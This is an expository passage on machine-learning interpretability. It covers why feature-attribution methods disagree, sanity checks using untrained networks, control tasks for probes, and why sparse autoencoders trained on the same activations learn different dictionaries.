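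*GRANITE* includes an algorithm that finds such regions. It tries many ways of splitting the data in two, keeps the split that most reduces the disagreement, and repeats this within each part. One test used hourly bicycle rentals from 2011 and 2012, with ten features describing the time and weather. For a gradient-boosted model, which combines many decision trees, the algorithm split the data by working day and hour. Rentals peak at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days, so a single average curve for the hour doesn't describe either kind of day. For a neural network trained on the same data, 26% of the disagreement between the first two measures remained after one round of splitting, 10% after two, and 3% after three.

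Three rounds of splitting can create up to eight regions, which is still manageable. The method works less well when an effect changes gradually. If X₂ were uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, splitting at zero would only halve the typical gap. A smooth interaction may need so many regions that the result is no longer easy to read, a limit *GRANITE* acknowledges.

### A second conflict from correlated inputs

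X₄ doesn't interact with any other feature in this function, but methods can still disagree about its effect. To measure the effect of X₄ alone, an analyst fixes it at 2 and fills in values for the other features. Marginal methods draw those values from the whole dataset, while conditional methods draw them only from cases where X₄ is also 2.

With marginal filling, the effect of X₄ is 2 × 2 = 4. With conditional filling, X₃ is nearly always 1, because X₄ is much less likely to be 2 when X₃ is −1. X₃ then averages about 0.96, which raises the effect of X₄ to about 4.96. The effect of X₃ changes more, from 1 with marginal filling to 3 with conditional filling, because X₄ tends to be higher when X₃ is 1.

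*GRANITE* gives a theorem for this conflict too. Let r be the probability of a set of filled-in values given the features already fixed, divided by their probability in the data as a whole. For explanations of single predictions, the gap between the conditional and marginal scores is what the method would return if it explained this quantity instead of the output:

δ(x, S) = E[(r − 1) f(x_S, X_rest)]

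Here x_S are the fixed features, X_rest are the others, and the average uses marginal filling. When the inputs are independent, r is always 1 and the gap disappears. When X₄ is fixed at 2, δ is 0.96, the difference found above.

This gap depends on the data as well as the model, so it could appear for the same network in one population and not in another. Conditional filling can even give credit to a feature that the model ignores. If f = X₁ and X₂ is always an exact copy of X₁, the marginal Shapley value of X₂ is zero, but its conditional Shapley value is half the total credit. An engineer who wants to know which columns the model uses would want the marginal value, while an auditor looking for stand-ins for a protected attribute might prefer the conditional one.

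Splitting the data helps here too. Among cases with X₃ = 1, the average of X₄ is 1, and both ways of filling in give X₄ an effect of 2 × (2 − 1) = 2. This differs from both 4 and 4.96 because the comparison is now with the region's average instead of the average of all the data. In the bicycle data, three rounds of splitting left 11% to 16% of this kind of disagreement, depending on the model.

Correlated inputs can also make the model itself arbitrary. If b always equals a, the functions 2a + b and a + 2b give the same output, so both fit the training data equally well. Yet their weights rank the two features in opposite orders. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear (one is a linear function of others). They show that the ranking of a collinear pair amounts to a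 coin flip. They checked their results in the proof-checking language Lean, and recommend averaging SHAP values over an ensemble of models.

### What the theory leaves out

These theorems describe exact quantities, but most software estimates them from samples. *GRANITE* excludes estimation error from its definition of disagreement, but in practice the error can be large. Han and colleagues know of no implementation of LIME that holds out some of the changed copies to check the fit. Conditional filling needs enough real cases similar to the one under study, and these become scarce as the number of features grows.

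Some methods also fall outside the theory, such as layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT, which pass scores backward through a network using their own rules instead of ordinary gradients. Han and colleagues point out that such methods can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function. Because the scores depend partly on how the network implements the function, no simple model fitted to its outputs could reproduce them. *GRANITE*'s theorems cover only methods that remove or replace features, which excludes the plain gradient.

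### Training a model so that its explanations agree

Another approach is to change the model. In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) trained networks both to predict accurately and to produce similar scores under two attribution methods, gradient and integrated gradients. A parameter λ between 0 and 1 set how much weight training gave to agreement.

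Agreement here is the share of feature pairs that two methods put in the same order. On California housing data, with λ at 0.5, agreement between gradient and integrated gradients rose from 87% to 96% on new data. It also rose between methods that played no part in training, for example from 56% to 79% for SmoothGrad and LIME.

The cost in accuracy varied between datasets:

| Dataset | Linear model | Ordinary network | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.75 |
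|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 74.4% | 79.1% | 79.0% | 77.9% |
| California housing | 81.5% | 84.9% | 83.2% | 82.5% |
| Electricity | 73.3% | 81.3% | 80.1% | 79.0% |

Schwarzschild and colleagues consider the loss acceptable because the networks still beat a linear model. But on the housing data, the ordinary network was only 3.3 points better than the linear model. Training for agreement at λ = 0.5 removed about half of that advantage, and training at λ = 0.75 removed nearly three quarters of it.

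Networks might also learn to produce explanations that agree but mean nothing. To test this, Schwarzschild and colleagues added columns of random numbers to the data and counted how often one appeared among the top five features. On the electricity data, this happened in 11.8% of LIME explanations for the ordinary network and 9.1% for the network trained to agree. They found no systematic increase and concluded that the training had not corrupted the explanations. But for SHAP on the housing data, the figure rose from 8.7% to 20.4%, which is less reassuring.

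The trained networks became more nearly linear, but that alone does not seem to explain the agreement. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested this by making other networks more linear with weight decay, a standard technique that keeps weights small, and agreement hardly improved. One reason may be that even on a perfectly linear model, such as 2a + b, methods that return w and methods that return w times x can rank the features differently.

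The benefit of agreement is that the choice of method matters less; Schwarzschild and colleagues don't claim that it makes a model easier to interpret. Some auditors look for faults where explanations disagree, so a company could also use training for agreement to remove a warning sign.

### When agreeing methods give the wrong answer

Even methods that agree may not give users the information they want. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) studies methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the input being explained and its output on the reference input. It is linear if its explanation of a sum of functions is the sum of its explanations of those functions.

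The problem appears even with one feature. Compare f = x with h = 3x − 2x² at x = 1, using 0 as the reference. Both functions rise from 0 at the reference to 1 at x = 1, so every complete method gives x a score of 1 in both cases. But at x = 1, f has a slope of 1 and h has a slope of −1, so a small increase in x would raise f and lower h. Any rule that uses only the score to predict whether the output would rise must treat both functions the same way, so it does no better than random guessing on this pair.

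Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can happen for any moderately rich class of models, including neural networks. Their results cover several common uses of attribution: describing how a model behaves near an input, finding features it should not rely on, and telling people what to change to get a different decision. These are worst-case results, so the scores may still work on some networks.

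The gradient correctly describes the effect of a small increase, with a value of 1 for f and −1 for h. On h, integrated gradients and SHAP agree with each other but not with the gradient. Someone who trusted the majority, as Kamp and colleagues cautiously suggest, would reject the only one of the three methods that is right about a small increase.

These theorems limit what a user can conclude from the scores of one method. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* treats them as proof that disagreement between methods is unavoidable, but they don't show that, and the complete methods in this example agree perfectly.

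Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what the user needs to know, then running the model on changed inputs to find out. They find that this can outperform many more complicated attribution methods. For h, a single run at x = 1.1 gives 0.88, which shows that the output falls.

### Matching the questions before reporting a disagreement

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a four-step check for anyone who finds that two methods conflict:

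1. Make sure that both methods explain the same output and divide the input into the same features. A probability and the raw score behind it are different outputs, and pixels and image regions are different features.
2. Compare the references and the ways of filling in missing features.
3. Estimate each method's error by comparing its result with one from a longer, more precise run.
4. Report a real disagreement only if the first three steps do not explain it.

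The two scores for X₄ fail at the second step, because one method used marginal filling and the other conditional filling. Two LIME explanations that differ only because of their random seeds fail at the third step.

The three loan scores for heavy debt pass all three steps, because they use the same output, features and approved profile, and contain no estimation error. The check doesn't cover how a method divides up interactions, so an analyst who followed it would report a real disagreement. That report would be useful here, because the gap comes entirely from the interaction between debt and missed payments.

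## Explanations of untrained networks, and why agreement can be shared error

Two methods can agree because both produced the same artifact, and their agreement gives nobody a reason to look for it. One way to catch artifacts is to run a method on an untrained network, which has random weights and has learned nothing about its task. Whatever the method finds there must come from the method, the input or the network's design, so those findings are a baseline for the same method's results on a trained network.

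### Scrambling the weights of an image classifier

For images, attribution scores are usually shown as a saliency map, a picture in which high-scoring pixels stand out. Developers had often judged these methods by how convincing the maps looked. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the weights of trained classifiers, including the photograph classifier Inception v3, with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input. After each step they recomputed the map and compared it with the original.

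| Method | How it works | Map after scrambling |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Slope of the output for each pixel | Changes |
| GradCAM | Slope of the output for each part of a late layer's activation | Changes |
| Guided backpropagation | Gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network | Hardly changes |
| Guided GradCAM | GradCAM multiplied by guided backpropagation | Hardly changes |
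| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Slope multiplied by pixel value | Keeps the outline but loses the signs |

Gradient times input and integrated gradients still showed the outline of a bird after many layers were randomized. The ranking of pixels by absolute score also stayed similar. But when the comparison included the scores' signs, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

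For example, an image might have four pixels, (0, 0, 3, 5), with a black background on the left and an object on the right. A linear network with weights (2, −1, 1, 2) gives gradient times input scores of (0, 0, 3, 10), and random weights of (−1, 2, −2, 1) give (0, 0, −6, 5). One sign has flipped, but both maps leave the background blank and mark the object. Integrated gradients with a black reference image multiplies by the same pixel values, so it produces the same outline. The two methods will therefore agree on where the object is whatever the weights are. Both calculations are correct, since a black pixel contributes nothing compared with a black reference, but the outline doesn't show that the network has learned to recognize the object.

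Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks outlines without using a network. The two looked very similar, especially for guided backpropagation.

In another test, they left the weights alone and shuffled the training labels. The network could then fit its training images only by memorizing them, and it did no better than guessing on new images. The gradient's maps differed substantially from those for a network trained on the correct labels, but guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit.

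A method that fails these tests can't help anyone debug a model, because its output hardly depends on the model. Passing them is much weaker evidence that a method is useful. A method that turned the weights into meaningless numbers would also pass, because its output would change whenever the weights did.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the outcome depends on the task. In a photograph of a single bird, a correct map of a trained network may cover much the same pixels as an outline of the bird, so the maps before and after scrambling could look alike because of the photograph. Yona and Greenfeld therefore built images with two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. On these images, both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined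 the label, and both gave a visibly different map for a random network. They concluded that this kind of test gives no reason to prefer either method.

The two findings are compatible. On the photographs, guided backpropagation gave almost the same map for a trained and a scrambled network, so a user could not have told from the map which network produced it. The method succeeded on the two-object images, so it doesn't fail this way on every task, but that success may not carry over to photographs. An advantage of the two-object images is that part of the right answer is known in advance, because a network that reliably names the digit must be using the digit.

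### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. Researchers often judge their latents by whether someone can describe what activates them, but Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that latents from networks with random weights pass this test too.

They trained SAEs on five versions of each model in Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. One version was the ordinary trained model, and another was the model before training. Two more had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, but one of these kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token (a word or piece of a word) at the input. The last version, a control, had trained weights but received fresh random noise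 in place of each token's embedding, so the same token had a different input each time it appeared.

To score a latent, a separate language model read passages that activated it and wrote a description. The model then read passages with certain tokens marked and used the description to judge which marks were in the right place. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect score is 1.

Heap and colleagues report results for 16 latents from each version of the largest model. The table gives averages over those latents, along with a measure of how widely each latent's activity spreads across tokens. A spread of zero means the latent responds to a single token.

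| Version of the model | Description score | Spread, layers 0–8 | Spread, layers 16–28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.85 | 0.09 | 0.52 |
| Random weights, trained embeddings | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Random weights throughout | 0.87 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Before training | 0.84 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Trained weights, noise as input | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

Sixteen latents is a small sample, but Heap and colleagues found the same closeness across model sizes and when they scored 100 latents per layer.

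The control suggests that the high scores come from the consistent way words are represented. In the random networks, a given word always enters as the same list of numbers. Random weights transform that list consistently, so an SAE can still learn to pick out the word. When the input is noise, that consistency disappears and the scores fall to chance. Heap and colleagues leave open whether random networks preserve a sparse structure already present in text or add to it, since their experiments on small artificial datasets gave some support to both ideas.

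The spread does separate the trained network from the random ones. In a late layer of the fully random network, one latent responded only to "vegetables" and had a description score of 0.96. A latent halfway through the trained network responded to several words about funerals and death. It scored only 0.87, although it is much more likely to reflect something the network learned. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score is not enough to show that an SAE has found learned computations, but they do not conclude that SAEs fail on trained models.

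Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, instead kept the language model trained and made parts of the SAE random. One version fixed the dictionary's directions at random values. Another let training move each direction only a limited distance from its random start. A third fixed at random values the weights that determine which inputs activate each latent. These restricted SAEs came close to ordinary ones on several standard tests. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 for ordinary SAEs on descriptions, 0.69 against 0.72 on predicting concepts from a few latents, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing facts in the model.

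The version with limited movement is less random than it sounds. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, which still allows a learned component up to 0.6 times the length of the whole direction. But the team also built artificial activations from 3,200 directions it had chosen, so it could check how many the SAEs recovered. In the more realistic of two settings, three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the directions while explaining about 71% of the variation in the activations. The fourth recovered 43%. An SAE can therefore do well on several standard tests without finding the right dictionary, so agreement between those tests adds less support than their number suggests.

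### Control tasks for probes

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang had already proposed a baseline for probes that leaves the network alone and changes the labels. A probe that labels words as nouns or verbs might be reading grammar from the activations, or it might identify each word and output a memorized label. In a control task, researchers give each word in the vocabulary a random label, use that label wherever the word occurs, and train the same kind of probe on those labels. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes labeled parts of speech about as accurately as probes with hidden layers but were more selective.

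The control assumes that only the probe can learn random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes this because an activation that identifies a word already contains the information needed to look up its random label. The paper's probe reached 94% on parts of speech and 74% on the control task. These scores made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

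Researchers now design the control to rule out the shortcut they suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. Patches from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting the position. The control therefore shuffles labels only among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main results did better than their controls.

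### A dead salmon and the case for explicit alternatives

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. They deliberately skipped the usual correction for running many tests, and a standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain whose signals appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs. If someone runs 1,000 tests and accepts any result with less than a 5% probability of arising by chance, about 50 will pass even when there is no real effect.

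*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reproduces the problem with BERT, an early transformer, after giving it random weights. Some patterns in its activations correlated with whether a movie review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests would remove the correlations, but it may not remove the probe's success, because a random network still passes on information about which words are in the review, and words such as "awful" reveal the sentiment. The right baseline for a probe on a trained network is therefore the same probe on a random network, not chance.

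The paper goes further and argues that researchers should treat any explanation as a statistical estimate, much like the result of a poll. It defines the error of an explanation e as

L(e) = E[D(q(network), S_e(q))], with q drawn from μ

Here q is a question about the network, such as what the output would be if a certain unit were zero. The true answer is q(network), the answer that follows from the explanation is S_e(q), and D measures the gap between them. The distribution μ determines how much each question counts. Researchers can ask only a limited number of questions, so the explanation that best fits the answers is only an estimate of the one with the lowest overall error. The paper therefore recommends reporting the estimate's uncertainty, the remaining error, and how the result compares with explicit alternatives.

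In the credit model, for example, the rule "refuse anyone with both heavy debt and missed payments" predicts the lender's decision for all eight possible applicants. If a coin toss had settled each case instead, there would be 2⁸ = 256 equally likely sets of decisions. Three rules have the form "refuse anyone with both of these problems", one for each pair of problems, so one of them would fit perfectly 3 times in 256, or 1.2% of the time. The perfect fit is therefore fairly strong evidence against coin tosses. If the researcher had allowed any list of applicants to count as a rule, some rule would always fit perfectly, so a perfect fit would not be evidence against coin tosses.

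Besides randomizing all the weights, a researcher can scramble a single block of layers, shuffle the labels, rotate the activations at random or use a partly trained copy of the network. Each addresses a different doubt. Scrambling one block, for instance, tests whether a result depends on what that block learned. These tests need not take much computing. If training made no difference to the result, the chance of the trained network beating all of 20 randomized versions would be 1 in 21, just under 5%.

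*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that many of the field's better methods are themselves statistical remedies, introduced one at a time. This is its response to researchers who would say that the field needs better methods rather than more statistics. It exempts exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses rather than test them. It also accepts that beating a random network is an easy test to pass, since several incompatible explanations may all pass it.

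### How much a second method adds

Suppose a claim about a network has a 0.5 probability of being true before anyone tests it. Each of two methods returns yes with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false. After one yes, the probability that the claim is true is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.3) = 0.73.

The value of a second yes depends on whether the methods make their errors independently. Errors are independent if, once we know whether the claim is true, one method's result gives no information about the other's. In that case, two yeses raise the probability that the claim is true to 0.8²/(0.8² + 0.3²) = 0.88. If the methods share all their errors, the second yes adds no information and the probability stays at 0.73. The middle column of the table covers a second method that copies the first method's result half of the time and is otherwise independent.

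| Results | Independent | Copies half the time | Shares all errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two yeses | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| One yes, one no | 0.43 | 0.43 | Cannot occur |
| Two nos | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.22 |

After a split, the probability is below 0.5 because, with these error rates, a no is stronger evidence than a yes. The probability is the same in both columns where a split can occur, since the results can differ only when the second method is not copying the first. So in this example, you need to know how much the methods share to interpret agreement, but not to interpret disagreement.

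Researchers can use untrained networks to estimate these numbers. If a method returns yes as often on random networks as on trained ones, its yes is no evidence of anything learned, and the probability stays at 0.5. Researchers can also run both methods on the same random networks. If each method gives a false yes 30% of the time and their errors are independent, both should give a false yes together 9% of the time. A figure close to 30% would show that they share their errors. The methods might also share errors that appear only in trained networks, which this test would miss.

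Methods with different designs are not necessarily independent. Stegenga and Menon argue in *Robustness and Independent Evidence* that evidence can rest on different materials, assumptions or theories and still lack the independence that the argument from agreement needs. Agreement can be weaker evidence than a single result. If the rates are still 0.8 and 0.3, but the two methods never miss the same true claim and always go wrong together on false ones, both return yes for 60% of true claims and 30% of false ones. Two yeses then give a probability of 0.6/(0.6 + 0.3) = 0.67 that the claim is true, less than the 0.73 from one.

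Philosophers of science call a result robust when different methods lead to it. In *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, Wimsatt (1981) traced the practice of checking for robustness to Aristotle and compared it to triangulation. In *Robustness analysis*, Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen (2023) write that philosophers still dispute how much evidence robustness provides, and that failing to find it can be valuable too.

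Schupbach (2018) argues in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* that formal definitions of diversity, which usually rely on probabilistic independence, do not capture what makes a second method useful. He proposes that a second method helps when it can rule out another explanation for the first result, such as an error the first method could have made.

A gradient times input map may highlight a digit because the network uses the digit, or only because the method multiplies by pixel values and the background is black. Integrated gradients multiplies by the same values, so agreement between the two methods doesn't show which explanation is right. The plain gradient doesn't multiply by pixel values, so if it also highlights the digit, the black background can't be the reason. But the plain gradient is one of the two factors multiplied in gradient times input, so those two methods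 are far from independent.

The same reasoning applies to two sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations but with different random starting weights. If both learned the same latents, the starting weights could not explain the agreement, but it could still be an artifact of the training penalty they share. In practice, they often learn different latents.

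## Two sparse dictionaries trained on the same activations

Training rewards a sparse autoencoder for reconstructing activations accurately with few active latents, but not for finding concepts that a person would name or for learning the same latents in separate runs. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) treats recovering a particular structure as a separate goal that needs its own test.

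### Why training can merge two concepts

With the rebuilt activation written out as b + Dz, the standard loss for an activation h is

L = ‖h − b − Dz‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

The columns of D are the dictionary's directions, and b is a fixed offset. As before, z lists the latents' strengths and λ is the weight of the penalty. Every direction must have length 1. Otherwise, training could shrink the penalty without changing the reconstruction by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.

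Suppose a network represents "animal" and "dog" as two perpendicular directions of length 1, called a and d. A text about a cat produces the activation a, and a text about a dog produces a + d. Here are two dictionaries that both rebuild these activations exactly:

| Dictionary | Active on a cat | Active on a dog | Penalty for a dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate latents | "animal" at 1 | "animal" at 1 and "dog" at 1 | 2 |
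| Combined latent | "animal" at 1 | "animal + dog" at 1.41 | 1.41 |

The vector a + d has length √2, so a single latent pointing in that direction can reconstruct it with an activation of about 1.41. Training therefore favors the combined latent, and the "animal" latent does not activate on dogs. An analyst who saw it respond to cats and horses would label it "animal" and wrongly expect it to respond to dogs too. Designs that limit the number of active latents also favor the combined latent, because it counts as one active latent instead of two.

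Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this problem feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*. They first trained an SAE on artificial activations built from four perpendicular directions. The SAE found all four when they appeared independently, but merged two of them when one appeared only alongside the other.

They then found the same pattern in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. One latent seemed to detect tokens that start with S, but it was inactive on "short", where a latent for that word was active instead. A linear probe for the first letter still identified "short" as starting with S. Removing the "short" latent reduced the network's ability to name the first letter far more than removing any other latent. This effect disappeared when the researchers first removed the part of the latent along the probe's direction. So the network was using the information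 that the probe had found and the "starts with S" latent had missed. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones.

Of two dictionaries, the one with the lower loss is better by the training objective, but training may not find it. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs on artificial activations with nested concepts. None recovered the true dictionary, and none merged the nested concepts. The SAEs reconstructed the activations almost perfectly, but most of their latents pointed well away from the true directions.

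### Runs that differ only in their random seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared SAEs that differed only in the random seed that sets their starting weights. Latents have no fixed order, so the researchers first had to pair them up. Each latent has encoder weights, which determine what activates it, and decoder weights, which are its direction in the dictionary. An algorithm gave every latent in one SAE its own partner in the other, choosing the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones). The researchers ran it once on the encoder weights and once on the decoder weights, and counted a latent as shared only if both runs gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

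Two SAEs with 131,072 latents each, trained on one feedforward layer of Meta's Llama 3 8B, shared only about 30% of their latents. Two SAEs with 32,768 latents each, trained on the much smaller Pythia-160M, shared 42%. Even among nine Pythia SAEs trained with different seeds, about 35% of a given SAE's latents had no match in any of the other eight.

Many unmatched latents still had a clear meaning. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 on a test where guessing would score 0.5. Its closest match in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10, so an analyst who had trained only that SAE would not have found such a latent.

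Sharing fell with dictionary size and rose with training length. SAEs trained with the penalty above also shared more latents than TopK SAEs, which keep the k most active latents and set the rest to zero. That ranking may not hold for other models. In *Beyond SAEs* (2026), TopK was more consistent than the other design on DINOv2, an image model, scoring 0.90 against 0.79 on one measure.

Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the shape of the loss, which has many local minima where training can settle. Counting shared latents can't show whether training settled in a worse minimum, which would make the disagreement a training error, or whether several minima fit equally well, in which case the dictionary is not identifiable.

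Shared starting weights can also make dictionaries agree. Paulo and Belrose note that Google DeepMind started every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection from the same seed. They think this probably helped another team match latents between neighboring layers in that collection.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained eight SAEs of different sizes, from 768 to 98,304 latents, on one layer of GPT-2 Small. Of the 1,536 latents in one SAE, 657 had a similarity below 0.7 to every latent in the smallest SAE. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding these unmatched latents to the smallest SAE usually improved its reconstruction of the activations, so it had missed some information entirely.

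Other latents in the larger SAEs each resembled several smaller-SAE latents. Leask and colleagues explain this with an imaginary network that represents three colors and three shapes. A small SAE can use six latents, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger one has room for nine, one for each combination, so only one is active at a time. The penalty for a blue square then falls from 2 to 1.41, as it did for the dog. Color and shape are independent, whereas every dog is an animal, so spare room in the dictionary is enough to make merging worthwhile even when neither feature implies the other.

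Leask and colleagues trained another SAE on the directions of a 49,152-latent GPT-2 dictionary to look for latents that combine simpler concepts. It broke the latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, German and words starting with a capital E. A language model that saw only descriptions of the parts picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, against 20% by chance. However, the parts explained only 55% of the variation in the directions. They conclude that no dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible units, and that researchers should choose the size that suits their task.

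### The case for one underlying dictionary

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) argues that all this variation is compatible with a single true dictionary. It assumes that every activation is a sum of at most K directions, called atoms, from a very large fixed set. If the atoms occur in enough different combinations, any smaller dictionary that rebuilds every activation exactly must sometimes use at least 2K latents for a single activation.

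Practical SAEs are too small to hold every atom and rebuild activations only approximately. For these, Peng and colleagues prove what they call the recovery principle. Number the atoms from most to least common, and let pᵢ be the probability that atom i is active in a text. An SAE with m latents recovers atom i if

pᵢ ≥ C × (pₘ₊₁ + pₘ₊₂ + … + p_M)

where M is the number of atoms and C is a constant that doesn't depend on m or M. The sum measures how often the atoms left over after the m most common ones occur. It shrinks as the SAE grows, so a larger SAE recovers more atoms, starting with the most common. Suppose pᵢ is proportional to 1/i². The sum is then roughly proportional to 1/m, and the guarantee covers a number of atoms proportional to √m. Making the dictionary four times as large doubles that number. In simulations, the researchers' SAEs recovered many more atoms than the theorem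 guarantees.

The theorem applies only to an SAE whose loss is close to the lowest possible and which is allowed to use the right number of latents at once. It also requires each atom to appear sometimes without each of the others, which rules out "dog" and "animal". Another theorem covers such hierarchies, but it requires the strengths of the broad and narrow concepts to vary, whereas the example above fixed both at 1. If a text produced a + 3d, the combined latent could get no closer than 2a + 2d. An SAE with enough capacity therefore does better with separate latents for the broad concept and its narrower versions.

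The theory makes three predictions:

1. Many latents in a small SAE have matches in every larger one.
2. SAEs trained on different texts share many latents.
3. Sufficiently large SAEs have latents for both broad concepts and their narrower parts, even where medium-sized SAEs have lost the broad ones.

Peng and colleagues trained TopK sparse autoencoders (SAEs) of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents, on two text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers, often for use in search. In the 4,096-latent SAEs, 73% of directions for one model and 69% for the other had a match in all five larger SAEs. Pairs of 16,384-latent SAEs trained on different texts shared 26% to 59% of their directions. With principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variation, the share never exceeded 15%.

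They tested the third prediction on hierarchies of letter prefixes, places and biological species. On average, the two largest sizes recovered each level of these hierarchies best. The table gives the share of words with each two-letter prefix that activated the best latent for detecting words starting with "a".

| Latents in the SAE | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
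| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle row, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" had absorbed the general latent. The dip disappeared when the researchers let the smaller SAEs use as many latents at once as the largest one did. They infer that a tight limit on active latents may be the main cause of this splitting.

### How much of the conflict is real

The three studies asked different questions of different models:

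| Study | Activations | What changed | Latents counted | Share matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | One layer of Llama 3 8B | Random seed | All latents in one of two equal SAEs | 30% |
| Leask and colleagues | One layer of GPT-2 Small | Size, 768 to 1,536 | Those in the larger SAE | 57% |
| Peng and colleagues | Text embeddings | Size, 4,096 and up | Those in the smaller SAE | 69–73% |

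The match rate depends heavily on which dictionary's latents are counted. If 73% of the latents in a dictionary of 4,096 have matches in a dictionary of 131,072, that is about 2,990 latents, or 2.3% of the larger dictionary. A large dictionary can therefore contain matches for most of a smaller one and still consist almost entirely of new latents.

The matching rules differ as well. Only Paulo and Belrose required the encoder weights to match, which is stricter. They also required one-to-one pairs, but their result hardly changed when they used each latent's nearest neighbor instead.

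Some of the reported sharing rates are similar, but the two teams interpret them differently. Peng and colleagues read 26% to 59% sharing as support for common atoms, while Paulo and Belrose read 30% and 42% as evidence against a universal list. The theory predicts "many" matches without giving a percentage, so either set of results could be consistent with it. Both teams also found that common latents are generally more likely to recur than rare ones, as the recovery principle implies.

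Paulo and Belrose write that SAEs seem to diverge as they grow, because the fraction of latents they share falls. But the number of shared latents could still rise. In the 1/i² example, a dictionary four times as large has twice as many guaranteed atoms, so their share of the dictionary halves. A falling percentage is therefore consistent with both views.

Leask and colleagues expect larger dictionaries to contain more combinations, while Peng and colleagues expect fewer. Their settings may explain part of the disagreement. Leask and colleagues' SAEs used about 35 to 44 latents at a time at every size, while Peng and colleagues raised the limit from 32 to 128 as their SAEs grew. Under Peng and colleagues' theory, too tight a limit would produce the combinations that Leask and colleagues found. But Chanin and colleagues concluded that changing size and sparsity was not enough to remove absorption,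 and most of the SAE designs that Korznikov and colleagues tried on artificial data missed most of the true directions. Peng and colleagues name activations inside language models as the next place to test their predictions. Until someone tests them there, their success on text embeddings is limited evidence about the models in the other two studies.

### An unstable ranking of important latents

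Some of the instability comes from massive activations, a few values in language models that are far larger than the rest. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) examined the middle layers of ten models and found that 70% to 99.9% of the variation in activations lay along a single direction.

If u is that direction and an activation is 100u, a TopK SAE can rebuild the activation with one latent along u, at a strength of 100. It can also use two latents along u + v and u − v, each at a strength of 70.7, where v is any unit vector perpendicular to u. The v parts cancel, so this solution is exact too. An SAE that may use 64 latents at once has room for either solution, so different runs can end up with different choices of v.

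Ablating one latent of the pair leaves 50u − 50v. This halves the u component and introduces a large v component that was not in the original activation. The resulting damage makes the latent look very important, but much of it comes from breaking the cancellation. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 latents whose removal did the most damage had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random. Anyone who used this ranking to choose latents to study would have mostly chosen ones that depend on the training seed.

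A penalty on strength removes the tie because it is 141 for the pair and only 100 for the single latent. Adding such a penalty to GPT-2's TopK SAEs raised sharing among the top 50 from 6% to 95%, with almost no loss of accuracy. The same kind of penalty that stops the "animal" latent from firing on dogs therefore fixes this artifact. Delisle and Tan also tried removing u from the activations before training and adding it back afterward, which raised sharing among the top 50 to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models.

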